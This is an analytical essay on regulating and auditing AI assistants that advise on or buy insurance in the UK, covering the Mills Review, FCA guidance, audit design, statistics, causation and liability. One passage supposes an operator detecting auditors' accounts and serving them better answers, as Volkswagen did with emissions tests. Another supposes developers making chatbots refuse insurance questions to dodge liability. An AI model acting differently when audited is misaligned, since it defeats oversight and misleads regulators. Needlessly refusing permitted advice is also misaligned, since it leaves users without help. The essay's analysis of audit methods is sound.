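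The review's July 2026 report, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), suggests that holding individual managers accountable could stop firms from treating penalties as a "priced risk". PPI fines failed in much this way. Alliance & Leicester's fine came to about £33 per policy, while each policy earned it hundreds of pounds. But Mills accepts that managers will find it harder to show they were in control once an AI system acts by itself and people only monitor the results.

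It is harder to tell whether the rules cover general-purpose chatbots. British financial regulation applies to activities rather than technologies, so a company needs authorisation if its business includes a listed activity such as advising on insurance. Regulated advice generally concerns a particular policy. A chatbot that answers "do I need payment protection?" without naming a policy would usually fall outside the rules, even though wrongly answering "yes" is the mistake that matters most here.

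The FCA says a developer can't avoid regulation just by calling itself a technology provider. A product can also become subject to regulation after launch. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an app that at first only presents financial information and later gains other functions.

| Assistant | Who answers for bad insurance advice | Can the user go to the ombudsman? |
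|---|---|---|
| A bank's or insurer's own | The firm and its senior managers, under FCA rules | Yes |
| A retailer's | The retailer, but under FCA rules only if its part in the sale is a regulated activity | Sometimes |
| A general-purpose chatbot | Usually nobody under FCA rules, though consumer law may help | Usually not |
| An agent that buys for the user | Depends on who provides it and what it does | Depends on the provider |

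In a survey of 5,026 UK adults for the Mills Review in April 2026, only 40% correctly said that they would have no formal route to recourse if a general-purpose tool gave them bad financial advice. The others didn't know or believed that some protection existed. One member of a focus group wondered whether users would turn out to have "signed this secret waiver".

About 26% agreed that tools such as ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice, and 36% disagreed. Mills summarises the 26% as trusting these tools for financial advice, which slightly overstates what they agreed to. Among the roughly eight million people (about 15% of adults) who already used AI for their finances, 57% agreed. Most of these eight million use it to explain or compare things rather than to make decisions.

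### Whether the perimeter will move

Mills recommended that within three to six months (by early January 2027) the FCA review the use of general-purpose chatbots outside the regulatory perimeter. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) states that the FCA will carry out this review, but Mills left the decision to the FCA's board and executives. As Albu describes it, the November statement explains the existing perimeter, which Parliament sets, without changing it.

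The recommendation lists savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt management as subjects for the review, but not insurance. Unless the FCA widens the scope, the review could miss the products most like PPI. Mills does want the FCA to monitor how chatbots make money, because referral fees and paid placement could create something very like insurance broking before the rules cover it. The report also recommends letting the FCA directly use consumer protection powers that the CMA now holds.

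Regulated firms complain that they can't offer the personalised help that chatbots already give. The government could relax the rules for firms or tighten them for chatbots. If developers needed authorisation whenever a chatbot discussed insurance, some would probably make it refuse to do so, and people with no protection for their income would lose useful advice. The government could compromise by regulating a chatbot's insurance advice only when its developer earns money from the purchase. That would deal with hidden commission but wouldn't cover honest mistakes, which could be just as expensive for the user.

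For now the FCA relies mainly on guidance. It published its examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026 and updated them on 1 December. Prickett (2026) reports in *UK FCA publishes report on good and bad uses of AI* that the FCA urged firms to focus on results for consumers and on resilience. The FCA also expects AI providers to explain clearly the limits of their models' financial information. Such warnings are useful, but a general notice that a chatbot makes mistakes doesn't help a user identify which answers are wrong.

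The FCA is also working with the CMA and the data protection and communications regulators through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the four regulators set out what they expect of companies launching such agents. Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026) quotes their complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". Regulators may therefore learn what some agents do at about the same time as the public.

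### What changes for each detection method

Citizens Advice noticed the problem with PPI because its advisers met people whose claims insurers had refused. Debt advisers have begun to see something similar with AI. They told the Mills Review about clients who had first asked a general-purpose chatbot, received wrong information and were then hard to steer back to a safer course. But a useless insurance policy will have the insurer's name on it and not the chatbot's. To spot a pattern, advisers would have to ask each client why they bought the policy and record the answer.

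Mystery shopping improves the most, because software can pose as thousands of customers and so find rare faults. Auditors can also test how an assistant behaved in the past, which PPI mystery shoppers could not do. If a developer has kept an old model, along with the operator's instructions and the web pages the model consulted, an auditor can put last year's questions to it. Developers regularly replace their models, though, so somebody would have to require them to keep the old ones.

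Auditors also need to test the product that customers use. In the shopping study described earlier, the consumer and developer versions of ChatGPT drew on largely different websites, and an assistant that remembers a user may give that user different answers from those it gives a new one. An operator could also detect the auditor's accounts and give them better answers, as Volkswagen's engine software did when it recognised emissions tests and reduced emissions. Comparing the test results with a sample of real conversations would make this harder to hide.

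Reviews of firms' files would also be more informative. PPI sales files seldom recorded what the seller had said, whereas an operator can keep full transcripts of conversations and have a second model check them all. But the second model would raise false alarms. Suppose 1% of a million conversations contain a mis-sale, and the model catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 58,500 conversations, of which only 9,000, about 15%, would contain a mis-sale. People would still have to read a sample of the flagged conversations, and some of the others to see what the model had missed.

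The developer of a general-purpose chatbot has a record of the advice but not of the purchase, because the user bought the policy somewhere else. The insurer recorded the purchase but doesn't know what prompted it.

Investigators could ask for an assistant's standing instructions and training data, as the FSA asked for scripts and bonus schemes. An instruction to push the protection plan would be strong evidence. If there were no such instruction, investigators would have to rely on how the assistant behaves.

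Complaints would still come late, but AI could make them easier to make. An assistant could go through old bank statements, find a forgotten policy and draft the complaint, which would have saved many PPI customers a claims firm's fee. Mills reports that AI already makes some complaints clearer, while others arrive full of irrelevant legal arguments that put extra strain on firms and the ombudsman. PPI firms received 46.7 million enquiries from people asking whether they had ever had a policy. If agents could send an enquiry to every bank in minutes, firms could receive far more before the next deadline.

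The FCA could also look for bad policies instead of bad advice. It already collects claims ratios, which it can use to identify poor-value products regardless of who recommended them. Mills proposes also using AI tools to monitor complaints, prices and customer outcomes across many firms in near real time, while human supervisors decide what to do. If an update to a popular model led 40 insurers to each sell 50 extra unsuitable policies a month, individual insurers might not notice, but the total would be 2,000.

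The CMA has similar ambitions. The website Shadow AI Watch quotes it as saying in March 2026 that it could use AI to detect breaches of consumer law "at an unprecedented pace and scale". This statement is not evidence that the CMA's tools have caught any mis-selling.

### An audit that counts both kinds of mistake

An auditor could write several hundred pairs of fictional borrowers, with the two in each pair differing only in what determines whether they need the cover. Both might earn £28,000 and want to borrow £5,000, but one has a year's sick pay and £15,000 in savings, while the other has no sick pay and £300. Advisers whose pay doesn't depend on their conclusions would decide beforehand what each borrower should do.

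In half of the conversations the borrower would mention the deciding fact at the start. In the other half they would reveal it only if the assistant asked. The auditor would then score each conversation in four ways:

| What the auditor counts | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| False claims of need | Saying that the lender requires the insurance |
| Eligibility questions | Never asking whether the borrower is self-employed |
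| Unneeded cover recommended | Telling the borrower with ample savings and sick pay to buy |
| Needed cover missed | Telling the other borrower to refuse the lender's policy without suggesting an alternative |

Without the last count, an assistant that rejected all insurance would score very well. The auditor should also report the counts separately, because an average could hide the most harmful mistakes.

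The number of test conversations an auditor needs depends on the error rate they want to rule out. If an assistant makes no mistakes in n independent trials, the auditor can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. After 300 clean trials that limit is 1%, which would still allow 10,000 bad answers in a million conversations. If all 10,000 people bought the £80 warranty from the earlier example, they would waste about £650,000 in total. If they bought the single-premium PPI policy that cost £1,275 with interest, they would pay £12.75 million. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials.

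Comparing two assistants, or the same assistant before and after an update, takes more trials. The number needed in each group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To tell an error rate of 10% from one of 15%, the auditor needs about 680 trials per group. To tell 1% from 1.5%, which is the same proportional increase, takes about 7,700. Human mystery shoppers could hardly manage that, but software could.

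These figures assume independent trials, but answers to a repeated question tend to be similar. If an auditor asks 30 questions ten times each, and the answers to any one question are fairly similar (a correlation of 0.5), the 300 trials provide about as much information as 300/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or 55, independent ones. With no mistakes found, the error rate could still be just over 5%. It is therefore better to write questions for more borrowers than to repeat the same ones.

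A good result also applies only to the model, instructions and app that the auditor tested. After a significant update, the auditor would have to start counting again.

### Finding the people who lost money

Suppose an audit found that a chatbot had told people for six months that a type of insurance was compulsory. The developer could search its logs for that answer and send a correction to everyone who received it. The correction would arrive sooner than the PPI letters, which firms sent years after the sales. It would not reach people who had used the chatbot without an account or deleted their conversations, and some recipients would ignore it, as nearly two thirds did with the PPI letters.

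The developer would still not know who had bought a policy. Matching its logs with insurers' sales records would help, but many users might object to having their private conversations combined with financial data on a very large scale. Referral fees make the match easier because the payment links the conversation to the sale. Customers may therefore find it harder to get their money back when the assistant made an honest mistake, with no fee to trace, than when commission drove its advice.

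### Proving that the advice caused the purchase

A saved conversation proves what the chatbot said, but not that the user bought the policy because of it. If the conversation no longer exists, an auditor could put the user's question to the old model many times and see how often it gives the bad advice. The table gives invented figures for 100 users who asked the same question and did not need the cover.

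| | Told to buy | Told not to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 30 | 70 |
| Users who bought | 12 | 7 |
| Users who would have bought even if told not to | 3 | 7 |

Although the model gave bad advice only 30% of the time, 12 of the 19 buyers (63%) received it, because people told to buy were more likely to do so. Any one buyer could therefore show, on the balance of probabilities, that they had received bad advice. But only nine of the 19 (47%) bought because of it, so none of them could show by the same standard that the advice had caused their purchase.

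The PPI complaint rules avoided this problem by presuming that the customer would not have bought the policy if the sale had not been seriously flawed. The same presumption here would make all 19 buyers eligible for repayment, including ten who bought for reasons other than bad advice. A scheme could instead pay every buyer 47% of their loss. The total would be right, but the nine people who bought because of bad advice would get less than half of what they had lost.

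An assistant's role in a sale is easier to prove when it buys for the user. If its log shows that it accepted a pre-ticked policy, nobody has to guess whether the user followed its advice.

### Calculating the loss

Refunds for unneeded cover could be calculated as they were for PPI, by returning the price with interest and deducting any claims paid. But the sums may be small. A PPI refund often justified the effort of a complaint, whereas a firm's fee for one ombudsman case could be several times the price of an £80 warranty. Small losses would need to be refunded automatically or through one claim on behalf of everybody affected.

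Wrongly advising someone against insurance can cause much larger losses. Suppose a chatbot tells someone not to buy income protection, and two years later they are too ill to work for a year. If a £30-a-month policy would have paid £1,000 a month for that year, they have lost £12,000 in benefits and saved £720 in premiums, a net loss of £11,280. To be compensated, they would also have to show that they would have bought the policy and that the insurer would have accepted them. PPI redress offers no precedent, because it was for people who had bought a policy.

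If a scheme compensated only one kind of mistake, developers would have reason to make their chatbots err in the other direction.

### Deciding who pays

The AI system itself can't pay. Mills cites the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, as saying that AI systems have no legal personality and nobody can sue them. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews an article by the American legal scholar Deborah DeMott, who regards an AI agent as a tool that a developer makes and a user deploys. She does not consider it the legal agent of either, however independently it operates.

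British courts need not agree with DeMott, but the argument would help some customers and harm others. If an assistant is a tool, a lender that uses one to sell insurance is responsible for what the assistant says. In *Plevin*, Paragon was not responsible for the broker's failings because the broker was not acting on its behalf, but a lender running its own assistant could hardly use that defence. On the same reasoning, though, a customer whose own assistant buys an unwanted policy has probably bought it themselves.

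When a general-purpose chatbot gives the bad advice, the customer's money goes to a seller who may have done nothing wrong, and the developer who made the mistake may have earned nothing from it. If the customer could never have claimed on the policy, the seller should usually refund it, because the chatbot's involvement does not excuse the seller from checking eligibility. The case for holding the developer liable is stronger when the customer could have claimed on the policy but didn't need it, since only the developer can correct the model. Such liability might persuade developers to stop their chatbots from discussing insurance at all, so it might be sensible to cap it or to exempt mistakes that developers correct promptly.

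It can also be unclear what a user has consented to when an agent makes the purchase. According to Business Quarter, the FCA tells consumers that they can approve each transaction or let an agent act within limits set in advance. A spending limit would not show whether the user had agreed to an add-on. If a user allows an agent to spend up to £600 on a flight, and it buys a £540 ticket with £40 of insurance, it has stayed within the limit even though the user never agreed to the insurance. The user's instructions would need to cover the kinds of product the agent may buy as well as the price.

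The FCA has asked firms to consider whether to accept payments from agents, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. A&O Shearman expects firms that cannot tell who would bear a loss caused by someone else's agent to require the customer's own confirmation at each step. That would create the kind of pause Which? favours, and a separate confirmation for the insurance would also record whether the customer had agreed to buy it.
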